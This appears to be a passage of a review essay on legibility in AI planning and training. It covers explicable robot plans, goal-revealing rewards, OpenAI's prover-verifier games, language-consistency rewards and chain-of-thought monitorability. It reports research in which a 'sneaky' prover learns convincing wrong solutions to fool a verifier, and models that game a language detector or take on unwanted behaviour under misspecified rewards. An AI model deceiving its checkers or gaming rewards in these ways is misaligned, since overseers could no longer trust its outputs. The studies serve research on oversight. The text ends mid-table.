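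In the study, 27 people played the supervisor. Each saw 12 maps with a plan drawn in and judged whether it was the best possible plan. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and could give up 5 points for an explanation. They asked for explanations much less often when the plan was explicable. They asked about as often for balanced plans as for the robot's optimal plans, since both looked wrong on the old map. Balanced plans therefore shortened the robot's explanations but didn't make its behavior less puzzling.

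People asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was explicable, and so the best possible one on the map they saw. Chakraborti and colleagues think this happened because the scoring encouraged caution and because people don't always find the best route. The participants had also been told that they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible plan, although no such plan appeared. People also seemed to fall into two groups, one much more inclined to ask than the other, so a single value of α would probably not suit everybody. The sample was small and narrow (22 men and 4 women aged 19 to 31, and one person who gave no details).

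MEGA also needs a complete model of what the person believes, and it must solve a new planning problem for every correction it tries. With ten differences between the models, the slowest test problem took about an hour and a half.

### Learning what people expect

An agent that learns by trial and error can pick up people's expectations from their feedback. Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, trained agents to maximize

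expected return + λ · explicability

Explicability here compares the probability distribution of routes the agent takes with the distribution of routes the person expects. It is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, so its highest possible value is 0. To estimate it, the researchers show people pairs of short clips, ask which is closer to what they expected, and fit a reward that predicts their answers. They add this learned reward to the task reward.

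The derivation also produces a bonus for randomness in the surroundings. Where outcomes are random anyway, it matters less that the agent and the person would choose different actions. Taken alone, this bonus draws the agent toward places where the results of its actions are less certain, which is odd for a reward meant to make behavior match expectations.

Gong and Zhang tested the method on four simulated courses where reaching the goal earned 100 points, using simulated observers with false beliefs. The table compares the method's average return with that of an agent trained on the task reward alone.

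| Course | What the observer wrongly believes | Task reward only | With explicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent may fall into a pit if it passes close by | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| 2 | The same, with a different layout | 95.7 | 94.1 |
| 3 | Ice is slippery and sand is easy, but the agent gets stuck in sand | 94.5 | 96.8 |
| 4 | The same, but sand only makes the route more costly | 93.3 | 92.4 |

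On the first two courses, the explicable agent detoured around the pit and lost about 2 points. The third and fourth courses illustrate the switching condition. The observer expected the agent to cross the sand on both. Crossing would have been disastrous on the third course, so the agent kept to the ice despite the bonus. On the fourth, sand was only a little worse than ice, and the agent crossed it. The higher return on the third course is probably due to chance, because both agents took the icy route and their returns varied by a few points from run to run.

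These losses are small, but Gong and Zhang chose λ by hand for each course, between 2 and 2.8, to bring out the differences in behavior. Their explicability scores are hard to interpret. The explicable agent scored 1 to 3 points higher than the other agent on every course, but all the scores lie between 90 and 95, even though explicability cannot exceed 0 by definition. The scores also follow the returns closely, so they seem to include more than the match with the observer's expectations.

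A driving experiment tested the method with people. A simulated car was following another on a sleety highway when the car in front suddenly slowed. Braking works poorly on such a road, but 12 of the 14 people whose answers counted expected it to work well. An agent trained only on the task reward steered into the next lane at once. One trained only on people's expectations braked, stayed in its lane and came dangerously close to the car ahead. The explicable agent braked first and then changed lanes.

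Eleven other people rated the three agents from 1 to 10. The explicable agent averaged 7.6, the one that only braked 5.9, and the one that steered at once 5.0. With so few raters, the order of the last two could easily be due to chance. But the raters showed no sign of preferring the safer of those two, and the bonus would reward an agent for matching these people's expectations. Gong and Zhang don't report how much return the explicable agent gave up in this test.

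### Learning to reveal a goal

Other designers reward a learning agent for showing where it is going. In a maze experiment by Liu and colleagues, the reward R + βL led the agent to take a path that revealed its exit three steps earlier. They don't report how much task reward the agent gave up by taking this path.

Their bonus can also reward an agent for misleading the observer, because it measures only how uncertain the observer is, not whether the observer is right. Suppose the observer thinks two exits are equally likely, and the agent's next move makes the observer 90% sure of the wrong one. The observer's uncertainty, measured as entropy, falls from 0.69 to 0.33, so the agent earns a bonus. Some of the same researchers corrected this in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) by basing the bonus on how close the observer's belief comes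 to the true goal.

Faria and colleagues took a different approach. Their method, PoLMDP, replaces the task reward with a legible reward. For an agent whose true goal is n, the reward for taking action a in state s is

exp(k · Qₙ(s, a)) ÷ Σₘ exp(k · Qₘ(s, a))

Qₘ is the value of the action to an agent that is pursuing goal m and acts optimally afterwards. The sum runs over all possible goals, and k sets how strongly differences in value affect the reward. An action earns a high reward if it is worth much more for the true goal than for the others. For example, suppose an agent heading for exit B can choose between two moves, each with a value of 8. The first leads past exit A and would be worth 9 to an agent heading there, while the second leads away from A and would be worth 6. With k = 1, the first move earns 0.27 and the second 0.88. The second move makes the goal clearer and is just as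 good for reaching B. Faria and colleagues illustrate their method with a maze of this kind, in which the legible path is also one of the shortest.

When no such tie exists, the agent may have to take a worse route. The task then affects the reward only through the Q-values, and the agent earns reward for every distinctive step, even after an observer has recognized the goal. Liu and colleagues note in their paper on teams that it is difficult to guarantee that a PoLMDP agent will reach its goal.

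Faria and colleagues tested the method with 150 people, who watched videos of a robot moving through a maze with six colored areas and stopped each video when they thought they knew where the robot was going. People who watched the legible robot were right about 85% of the time, compared with 70% for a robot that followed the optimal policy. Their average time was also shorter, at 15.67 seconds compared with 18.22. Part of this time difference reflects accuracy rather than speed, because the researchers counted a wrong answer as taking the full length of the video. They don't report how much longer the legible routes were, so the observers' gain can't be compared with the robot's loss of efficiency.

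The method can also help a machine observer. In a further test, a learning program inferred an agent's goal from separate examples of its actions. It reached about 80% accuracy after five examples from the legible policy, compared with seven from the optimal one. When the program was given complete routes instead, its accuracy was about the same for both policies.

### When a partner acts on what it sees

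In most of these experiments the observer only watches. If the observer is a partner with work to do, the agent's detour may save the partner more work than it adds for the agent, so the team as a whole can perform better.

In their paper on teams, Liu and colleagues describe two agents that have to meet at one of several exits. Only the leader knows which one. When the leader takes the shortest route, the follower can't tell for the first five steps which of two exits the leader is heading for and ends up trailing behind, so the agents need 18 moves in total. When the leader takes a longer route that rules out the other exit early, the follower can take a shortcut and the total falls to 16. The leader travels farther, but a reward based on both agents' total moves would favor the detour even without a bonus for legibility.

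They then trained agents on a maze with four exits and varied the weight of the legibility bonus. With a weight of 0.01, their agents averaged a score of 0.89, compared with 0.54 for the best of five standard methods. With a weight of 0.1, the score fell sharply because the bonus was large enough for the leader to put showing its goal ahead of reaching it. The follower still got better at recognizing the goal, going from less than 70% accuracy without the bonus to nearly 100% with larger weights. A designer who measured only the follower's accuracy would therefore have picked the worse setting.

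The comparison with standard methods overstates what the bonus achieved, because Liu and colleagues' agents also had a component for recognizing each other's goals. The researchers ran a fairer test with two other learning algorithms, keeping this component but setting the weight of the bonus to zero. The bonus raised the success rate from about 15% to 20% with one algorithm and by about 10 percentage points with the other. With both, a larger weight lowered it again. Even with the bonus, both algorithms ended with lower scores than the simplest standard method, so the choice of learning algorithm mattered more than the bonus.

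*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) tested understanding and teamwork with people, but used different agents for the two experiments. A person and an AI agent could each walk to one of two goals on a grid, and they scored if they ended at goals of the same type.

In the first of these experiments, which concerned understanding, Yu and colleagues added a reward term proportional to log π(a | s, g), the logarithm of the probability that a model of a person gives to action a in state s when the goal is g. The penalty is small for an action that fits the goal well in this model and large for a very surprising one. They call the resulting policies explicable, but they tested whether people could infer the goal, which is closer to what Dragan and colleagues call legibility.

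Yu and colleagues showed 300 people short stretches of movement, 4 to 8 actions long, and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. When the agent had no bonus for being clear, people were right 55 to 60% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. The bonus made them more accurate, especially when it used a model learned from records of how people move. In an earlier experiment, that model had predicted 79% of people's moves, compared with about 45% for a model that assumed people take the shortest path. A bonus based on the shortest-path model therefore rewards the agent for being clear to an observer who differs a good deal from real people. Their main results don't include what these policies lost on the task.

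In the experiment on teamwork, 400 people each played with one of five agents trained to work with a partner. One agent, Belief-AI, had practiced with a simulated person who watches the agent, infers its goal and acts accordingly. Another, Behavior-AI, had practiced with a simulated person who moves like a real one but ignores the agent's intentions. People paired with Belief-AI did best, significantly better than those paired with Behavior-AI. This suggests that an agent can learn to account for its partner's inferences because doing so raises the team's score. It doesn't show that the log-probability bonus improves teamwork, since Belief-AI was not one of the policies from the experiment on understanding.

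In simulations, adapting to a partner's inferences helped only when the partner made them. Belief-AI, which adapts this way, scored 0.77 with a partner who infers goals, compared with 0.66 for Behavior-AI. With a partner who does not infer goals, Belief-AI scored 0.58 and Behavior-AI 0.63.

### Showing what the robot will not do

Sometimes people care less about where a robot is going than about what it might do on the way. In *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments*, Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan (2026) consider a cleaning robot in a house with a safe. An owner who suspects that somebody has programmed the robot to steal will not believe it when it says it is harmless. Its behavior may be more convincing, especially if a robot programmed to steal would have to give up a lot to behave the same way.

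The first of their two strategies is *preemptive commitment*, in which the robot makes the forbidden act impossible as early as it can, for instance by closing the door to the room with the safe. The planner gives the robot a heavy penalty at every step until it can no longer break the rule, and the ordinary task reward afterwards. The strategy was unavailable in two of the four types of test layout, which had no door to close.

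The second is *legible avoidance*. In every state, the planner looks for the action that would be least useful to a robot trying to break the rule, so the robot keeps well away from the safe. The robot could satisfy this by never doing its job, so Rani and colleagues require the value of the task to stay above a threshold ℓ. With a weighted sum, an agent gives up task value only as long as the gain in clarity is worth it. With a threshold, the robot never goes below ℓ, so the designer knows the largest possible loss in advance, but it will give up everything above ℓ for even a slight gain in avoidance.

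In one study, 30 people each guarded a valuable object while a robot from an unknown owner worked nearby. They could stop the robot at any time. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the robot's intention to cause damage at 1.40 with legible avoidance, 2.47 with commitment and 2.40 with the optimal route. They also found the avoiding robot more predictable than the others, but their overall trust did not differ significantly between the three (4.93, 4.43 and 4.70). Rani and colleagues don't report how much task value the robot gave up in these scenes by using legible avoidance or commitment.

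The participants stopped the committed robot in 27% of cases, the optimal one in 13% and the avoiding one in 7%. With 30 people, that is only eight, four and two interventions. The committed robot was probably stopped most often because it had to approach the valuable object before it could shut itself out, which looked like the start of a theft.

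## How much accuracy did training for checkable answers cost?

When a language model solves a math problem, its most important action is its final answer. An answer key settles whether that answer is right, so a bonus that leads the model to wrong answers lowers its measured accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI first measured this effect in July 2024. They rewarded a GPT-4-family model for solving grade-school word problems in a way that a much smaller model could check. Kim and Lee summarize the result as 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to answer correctly. This gap of 20 percentage points is the original "legibility tax", the accuracy lost by training for checkable answers.

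### From yes-or-no questions to open answers

The training method goes back to *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which describes a game about yes-or-no questions. A verifier is rewarded for answering correctly but can't solve the problem alone. A more capable prover always argues for "yes", even when the correct answer is "no", so the verifier can rely on the prover's messages only as far as it can check them.

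Anil and colleagues took their standard of success from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science about how a weak but trusted verifier can check the claims of a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. A verifier is *complete* if some prover can always convince it when the right answer is yes, and *sound* if no prover can convince it when the right answer is no.

In one test, a verifier had to decide whether the plus sign in a small image was blue. It could see only part of the image, so it depended on a prover to tell it where to look. When the plus was blue, the trained prover sent its position. When the plus was red, the prover sent the position of whatever patch looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier learned to reject it. The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The verifier still rejected almost all false claims, while another verifier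 that had trained with an always cooperative prover accepted all of them.

Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits to a strategy before seeing the problem, and the prover then responds optimally, the verifier is complete and sound in every equilibrium of the game. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that contain no information. The proof restricts which strategies the players may use, and Hammond and Adam-Day showed in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) that the guarantee fails when these restrictions are relaxed.

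In this game the prover chooses only its message, never its answer, so training can't cause an action shift. Kirchner and colleagues let the prover choose both. A solution in their experiment consists of written steps and a final answer, and they adapted the two definitions to fit:

- *Completeness*: on every problem, the helpful prover gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover from the same family of models could produce.

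They prove that a version of the game in which the verifier moves first is in equilibrium exactly when both properties hold. The proof assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, but no real language model can represent every such function. In practice, they looked for a prover that was usually right and a verifier that withstood a limited set of attacks.

### One round of training

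The prover and the verifier both started as language models with some light training on written math, including people's own solutions. The verifier in the main experiment had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its original training as the prover. The problems came from GSM, a collection of grade-school word problems with known answers, which the researchers enlarged with 100,000 problems generated by ChatGPT. They reserved half of the problems for training the verifier and half for the prover. Each round then had four steps:

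1. The researchers collect solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
2. They train a verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones. The difference between two scores translates into a probability. If one solution scores 1 point higher than another, the verifier in effect considers it 73% likely that the higher one is the correct one.
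3. They train a prover by reinforcement learning against this verifier. An instruction in the prompt assigns it one of two roles, each half of the time. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that do so.
4. They stop when the sneaky role's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful role's correct ones, and add the new solutions to the collection for the next round.

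Both models restart from their original weights each round, so only the collected solutions carry over. The next verifier trains on the tricks that fooled the last one, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones. Early sneaky solutions were often absurd. In one, the prover discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" at length before giving a number. Later ones tended to be sound except for a small slip, such as multiplying by 5 instead of 3.

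The sneaky prover needed more training in each round to catch up with the helpful one. This could mean the verifier was becoming harder to fool, or it could be a side effect of using one set of weights for both roles. The researchers therefore trained separate provers that only attacked, and these also needed more steps in later rounds. Larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the initial round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack for 8,000 training steps. Two of the three kinds of attack still fooled verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power until round 4.

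### What people could check in 45 seconds

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same starting model, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose quickly, but its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the text was largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

The researchers then hired 75 people to judge solutions from the different models. Each person had 45 seconds per solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, and saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. After leaving out four people who did no better than guessing, the researchers had almost 16,000 judgments. People were slower and less accurate when judging solutions from the model trained only for correctness. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024),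 people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from less heavily trained models. They had the most trouble with problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

Length alone would explain part of this. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who reviews an answer through a series of checks and sometimes makes a mistake. Each extra check helps expose a false claim, but it also gives the reviewer another chance to wrongly reject a true one. If a reviewer performs each check correctly 95% of the time, and mistakes are independent, the reviewer completes ten checks without a mistake 60% of the time and twenty only 36% of the time.

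During checkability training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they had judged the starting model's. The prover also became much better at math than the starting model, but by OpenAI's account it improved only half as much as with training for correctness alone, and this smaller gain is the tax. If OpenAI's figure and Kim and Lee's summary are both right, the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

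The test may exaggerate the difference in legibility. In each round, the researchers left out about a third of the problems because a prover's solutions to them were all correct or all incorrect. A more accurate model fails mainly on harder problems, so people may have judged the correctness-only model on a harder set. This can't fully explain the difference, though, because unintelligible text is hard to check even when the problem is easy.

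The evidence that people can resist misleading solutions is much weaker and doesn't establish soundness for human judges. It comes from an earlier pilot study in which ten people had a minute for each solution and judged the rounds in order over a month. They became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that practice or fatigue played a part. But if the decline is real, the training protected only the verifier, which would make sense because only the verifier had been trained on the misleading solutions from earlier rounds.

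### How weak should the verifier be?

The main results hold for a range of verifiers. Training progressed similarly when Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's computing power from a thousandth to about a sixtieth of the prover's, but it went wrong in different ways outside this range.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the prover ended up both inaccurate and hard to read. In one solution it repeatedly wrote that it would define "useful concepts", then gave a man's age in dollars. A verifier this weak may be unable to tell good reasoning from bad. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool. The researchers suggest that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to it. They also admit that better training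 settings might have helped at both extremes. Their human data on the largest verifier come from the flawed pilot.

If these results hold up, the amount of accuracy lost by training for checkable answers depends on the judge. A judge as capable as the prover can follow reasoning that people can't, so the prover can satisfy it without writing clearly for people. Training with such a judge therefore loses less accuracy than training with a weaker one, but the answers are also less legible.

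More recent evidence suggests that small models can judge much harder material than grade-school problems. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller open models trailed the leading commercial ones by at most about 10% in balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect proofs. The wording of the prompt could make a larger difference. One prompt biased models toward rejecting correct proofs and lowered the balanced accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 27.3%. A verifier with that bias would give a prover little reward for being right. The smaller models were also less consistent when they judged the same proof again. And grading a fixed set of proofs is easier than grading proofs from a prover that trains to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

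### When a wrong solution earns more than a right one

In the theory behind the experiment, any correct solution in the helpful role must receive a higher reward than any incorrect one, and the verifier's score only decides the order among correct solutions. A prover that maximizes this reward may change how it solves a problem, but the explanation bonus is never large enough to make it switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

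The researchers tried three rewards, and the one behind their main results does not follow this rule. They call it *signed relative convincingness*. Suppose the prover writes several solutions to the same problem. Let v be a solution's verifier score minus the average score of the group. In the helpful role, the reward is

- v, if the solution is correct and v is above 0
- −v, if the solution is incorrect and v is above 0
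- −1, if v is 0 or less, whether the solution is correct or not

A correct solution that scores slightly below average therefore gets a reward of −1, while an incorrect one that scores 0.3 above average gets −0.3. The table shows this calculation for four solutions with illustrative scores. The last column shows the *correctness-gated* reward, which equals the verifier's score for a correct solution and −2 for an incorrect one.

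| Solution | Verifier score | v | Signed relative reward | Correctness-gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | −0.3 | −1 | 1.0 |
| Correct | 1.2 | −0.1 | −1 | 1.2 |
| Incorrect | 1.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −2 |
| Incorrect | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −2 |

The signed relative rewards average −0.6, and the two incorrect solutions receive more than that, so training would make the prover more likely to produce them. With the correctness-gated reward, training would make the prover less likely to produce them.

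The order reverses again when an incorrect solution scores more than 1 above average. If the two incorrect solutions in the table scored 4.0 and 4.2, the group average would be 2.6 and they would receive −1.4 and −1.6. The correct solutions would still receive −1 each, so they would rank higher. The reward therefore favors a wrong answer over an unconvincing right one when the verifier slightly overrates the wrong answer, but not when it greatly overrates it.

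A correct solution that scores above average still gets a higher reward than any incorrect one, so a prover that can write a convincing correct solution has no incentive to write an incorrect one. The reversal matters on problems where the prover's correct solutions are hard to follow, or where it hasn't yet learned to present them well. The −1 also means that every solution at or below the average gets the same reward, right or wrong, so the prover learns nothing from whether those solutions are correct. This could slow its progress in math even if it never came to favor wrong answers.

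Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put convincing the verifier ahead of playing the assigned role, reversing the theoretical order, because training worked better that way. With the correctness-gated reward, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier fell from round 1 to round 3 and began to rise only from round 5, so the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

Their explanation is that the two roles developed different styles. The sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but was slow to learn to make them convincing, so its solutions looked different from the helpful prover's. A very small classifier could tell the two roles apart throughout training. A verifier trained on such solutions can learn to recognize the style without checking the math. With the signed relative reward, the roles were also easy to tell apart at first, but by the last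 round the classifier did little better than chance.

The researchers may not have found the best settings for the correctness-gated reward, and they did not test its solutions on people, so the most informative comparison is missing. If this reward had produced equally legible solutions with higher accuracy, the reversed order would be a likely cause of the accuracy loss, whereas equally low accuracy would have ruled that cause out.

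The third reward was the verifier's score alone, with no roles and no credit for being correct. Under this reward the prover eventually learned to write incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly, which is the clearest action shift in the experiment. The researchers ended each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. This collapse generally took longer in later rounds, and the prover reached a higher accuracy before collapsing when the verifier was larger, so the method made verifiers somewhat more robust. It is uncertain whether the method made solutions clearer to people, because the researchers found no significant change in people's accuracy over three rounds, but this result also comes from the flawed pilot.

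### Why were there more wrong answers?

If both models took the same test, an accuracy of 60% instead of 80% means that checkability training changed the model's answers on at least 20 of every 100 problems, compared with training for correctness alone. The number could be higher, since the checkable model may also have solved some problems that the other one missed.

The totals don't show why accuracy fell. The prover might have been able to find the right answer but switched to a wrong one that was easier to defend, as the grid robot does when it takes the straight route. Or it might have failed to find the right answer because it had to write for the verifier while still solving the problem. The second explanation seems more likely for grade-school math, where the right answer nearly always has a short, simple derivation and so is usually also the easiest to defend. The reward can favor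 an error only where the verifier scores it above the prover's correct solutions.

The prover could not reason in private because the verifier scored its chain of thought as the solution, so any false start or second attempt could lower its reward. The model trained only for correctness could solve a problem several times before settling on an answer, which may have contributed to its accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues say their measurement may therefore be too pessimistic. They suggest having a second model rewrite the reasoning, as Kim and Lee's translator does. Kim and Lee also suggest letting the prover reason before it writes its proof, since the lack of such reasoning may have been another main cause of the lost accuracy.

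Part of the accuracy loss may come from training one model for two opposite jobs, which has little to do with legibility. The same weights produced both helpful and sneaky solutions, and half of the prover's practice was in writing wrong solutions. The helpful prover's accuracy rose during each round and then fell toward the end, and the researchers think the shared weights may be the cause. The solutions that people judged came from the end of each round, after this decline. If the accuracy figures come from the same point, they include the decline, and using a separate sneaky model might remove that part of the loss.

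The size of the gap also depends on when training stopped. The checkable prover started over in each round and stopped when the sneaky solutions caught up, while the other model trained for a fixed number of steps. Kirchner and colleagues point out that they could have stopped the other model earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read, though they knew of no principled way to choose when. A fairer comparison would measure the accuracy of both methods at equal legibility.

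These results come from one set of easy problems with fairly standard solutions. The starting model had already seen some of the training problems, but training followed a similar course when the researchers began with a model that had no special preparation in math. On harder problems, the loss of accuracy could be larger because correct reasoning is more difficult to simplify, or smaller if writing a careful proof helps a model find its own mistakes. Training requires known answers, so the method can't be applied directly to questions that don't have them.

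### Attempts to repeat the result

Kim and Lee did the closest replication, rebuilding the original training with open models as a baseline for their own method. They used Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. They used a similar enlarged set of grade-school problems and tested each model on 1,024 of them.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Prover trained to be correct and checkable | 22.3% |
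| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |

The gap of about 35 points is far too large to be explained by chance in the selection of test questions. The checkable prover gained only 27% as much accuracy as the prover trained for correctness, compared with about half as much in the original experiment. As in that experiment, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall partway through each round.

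This result supports the direction of the original finding but not its size, because the method differed in several ways. Kim and Lee gave the sneaky prover the correct answer so that it didn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid. They also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, verifier training method and prompts. They stopped training at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one's scores. They had no human judges, so nobody knows whether legibility improved as accuracy fell.

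One of their changes, dividing the verifier's scores by their standard deviation as well as subtracting the average, may have increased the loss of accuracy. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, about two thirds of those above average then lie between 0 and 1. With the original penalty of −1, an incorrect solution in this range gets a higher reward than a correct one that scores below average. This would be true of most of the convincing errors, whatever the verifier's original scale.

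Other researchers have used parts of the method for different purposes. In *SPC* (2025), a separate "sneaky generator" inserts errors into correct reasoning to train a critic that finds them. An altered step counts as an error if another model reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. This gives the critic realistic mistakes to learn from, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a prover loses by writing for the critic. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues still cited the 2024 experiment for the finding that training a prover to write for a critic makes its solutions easier for people to check, but their own simulations used a language model in place of the person.

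A broader comparison of existing models gives some support to the idea that greater accuracy comes with less legible reasoning. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models on math, science and logic questions. They gave two much weaker models progressively longer openings of each chain and recorded how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to the weaker ones, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 for usefulness.

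This doesn't test the legibility tax, because the 12 models differ in many ways besides accuracy and the researchers didn't train any of them to be checkable. The pattern also has clear exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the third-highest accuracy and the most useful reasoning. Its chains of thought were long and repetitive, though, so a person with 45 seconds might still have struggled to check them.

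## What happens when a model's written reasoning is rewarded?

In the checkability experiments, the verifier scored a prover's reasoning and its answer together. Developers can also reward the chain of thought separately, for example for being in the user's language. Such a reward doesn't depend on the answer, but it can change the answer because the model writes its reasoning first and bases its answer partly on that reasoning.

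Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, draw this as a causal graph. The question influences the reasoning, and the question and the reasoning both influence the answer. The probability of an answer is therefore a sum over all the chains of thought the model might write:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) · P(answer | question, reasoning)

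Suppose a model reasons in English 90% of the time and in German 10% of the time, and is right 80% of the time in English and 60% in German. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 78%. If a reward for German makes the model reason in German 90% of the time and in English 10%, its overall accuracy falls to 62%, even though its accuracy in each language hasn't changed. But if the model gets its answer mostly from the question rather than from its written reasoning, the same reward can change the language of the reasoning without changing the answer.

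### Paying for one language

When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, the model's chains of thought mixed languages and were hard to read. The developers added a *language-consistency reward*, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a test of this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more during training, while with the reward its consistency held steady. The two versions did about equally well on AIME, a math competition for high-school students, but the version with the reward did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The paper plots these results without giving exact figures. The developers accepted the slightly lower performance because people prefer readable output.

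In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found a much larger drop in accuracy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on problems translated into Chinese or German. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model stopped reasoning in the language of its training questions. They then told it to keep to the language of the question, and in another version they also rewarded it for doing so. The table shows how often the models kept to the language of the question, and their average accuracy on math problems in six languages.

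| Training | Kept to Chinese | Kept to German | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese questions, correctness only | 0% | 0% | 61.3% |
| With the instruction | 99.6% | 97.3% | 53.7% |
| German questions, correctness only | 4.8% | 0% | 61.4% |
| With the instruction | 52.4% | 0% | 60.5% |
| With the instruction and the reward | 99.8% | 99.9% | 52.0% |

Accuracy fell sharply whenever the language of the reasoning changed, whether through an instruction or a reward. The German-trained model mostly did not follow the instruction and lost less than 1 point, but it lost another 8.5 points once the reward made it comply. The loss therefore seems to come from reasoning in a weaker language. A model might avoid it by reasoning privately in any language and writing a separate justification for the reader.

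Accuracy and language consistency each counted for half of the reward, so a model that reasoned in English on a German question could score at most 0.5, even if it was always right. Reasoning in German scored 0.5 before the answer was counted, so switching to German was worthwhile however much accuracy fell.

Huang and colleagues give an example in which the answer changes. A math club sells 54 cookies at three for $1, 20 cupcakes at $2 each and 35 brownies at $1 each, after spending $15 on baking. The model trained only for correctness reasoned in a mixture of English and German and found the right profit, $78. The version with the language reward reasoned in German, miscalculated total sales as $91 instead of $93, and answered $76. This is a single example the researchers chose, but the 9.4-point drop in average accuracy means many other answers must have changed too.

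Other experiments found the same trade-off. *Think Natively* (2025) removed the language reward from its method. Accuracy rose, but the model responded to every question in English. In *LANG* (2026), a prompting method raised the share of reasoning in the right language from 23.3% to 85.1%, and accuracy fell by 11.3%. *LANG* also presents a training method that gives the model hints adapted to each language. This method improved accuracy and kept the language almost perfectly consistent, so better training can reduce the trade-off.

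Rewarding a model for staying in the right language can sharply reduce its accuracy when it is weak in that language. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Hwang and others that included such a reward. The model kept to Swahili, but its accuracy on Swahili math problems fell from 14.0% to between 2.1% and 3.7%.

Lundin and colleagues prepared their own model more carefully. They started with a model that had extra training on African languages, then trained it on Swahili solutions before reinforcement learning. Their reward gave 0.5 for a correct answer and up to 0.25 for reasoning that resembled a reference solution in Swahili, but nothing if the format was wrong. Among correctly formatted responses, a wrong answer therefore always earned less than a right one, however good its Swahili. The model solved 79.2% of a set of grade-school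 problems. We can't tell from this figure alone whether it would have done better in English, but the earlier collapse was clearly avoidable.

Preparation also matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does sometimes. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for reasoning in Japanese. After 15,000 training steps, only 6 of 192 chains of thought contained any Japanese. A version with extra training on Japanese text switched to Japanese within a few hundred steps and eventually reasoned in it on every test, even when the questions were in English.

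On most English tests, the Japanese-reasoning model did about as well as similar models that reasoned in English, but it did worse on Japanese versions of a science test and a math test. Jinnai suspects this was because most of the training problems were in English. The model also scored lower on questions about everyday morality, both Japanese and translated from English, perhaps because its training concentrated on math, code and logic. The lower scores may therefore have little to do with reasoning in Japanese.

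Training also led the model to begin 84.8% of the chains of thought that Jinnai examined with a query about whether it was permitted to solve this type of question. The language reward did not call for this phrase, so training can change a model's text in ways that the designers did not mean to reward.

A model can also earn a reward for reasoning in a particular language without really reasoning in it. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines the method from *Think Natively*, which rewards a model for responding in the target language and for reasoning consistently with its own reasoning in English. An automatic detector checks the language, and a stronger model judges the consistency. The resulting chains of thought were often poor and full of English and Chinese words, with just enough of the target language to pass the detector. The researchers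 conclude that the trained model was still relying on its stronger English and Chinese reasoning.

### When the reasoning stays on the stated task

Reasoning can also fail to match behavior when nobody rewards the reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three language models on three tasks, with rewards that depended only on the output. For each task they wrote a true reward, which matched the instructions, and a misspecified one, which rewarded something else. They trained one copy of each model on each reward. The table shows how often the copies trained on the misspecified reward ended up with the unwanted behavior.

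| Instruction | What the misspecified reward paid for | Unwanted behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% |
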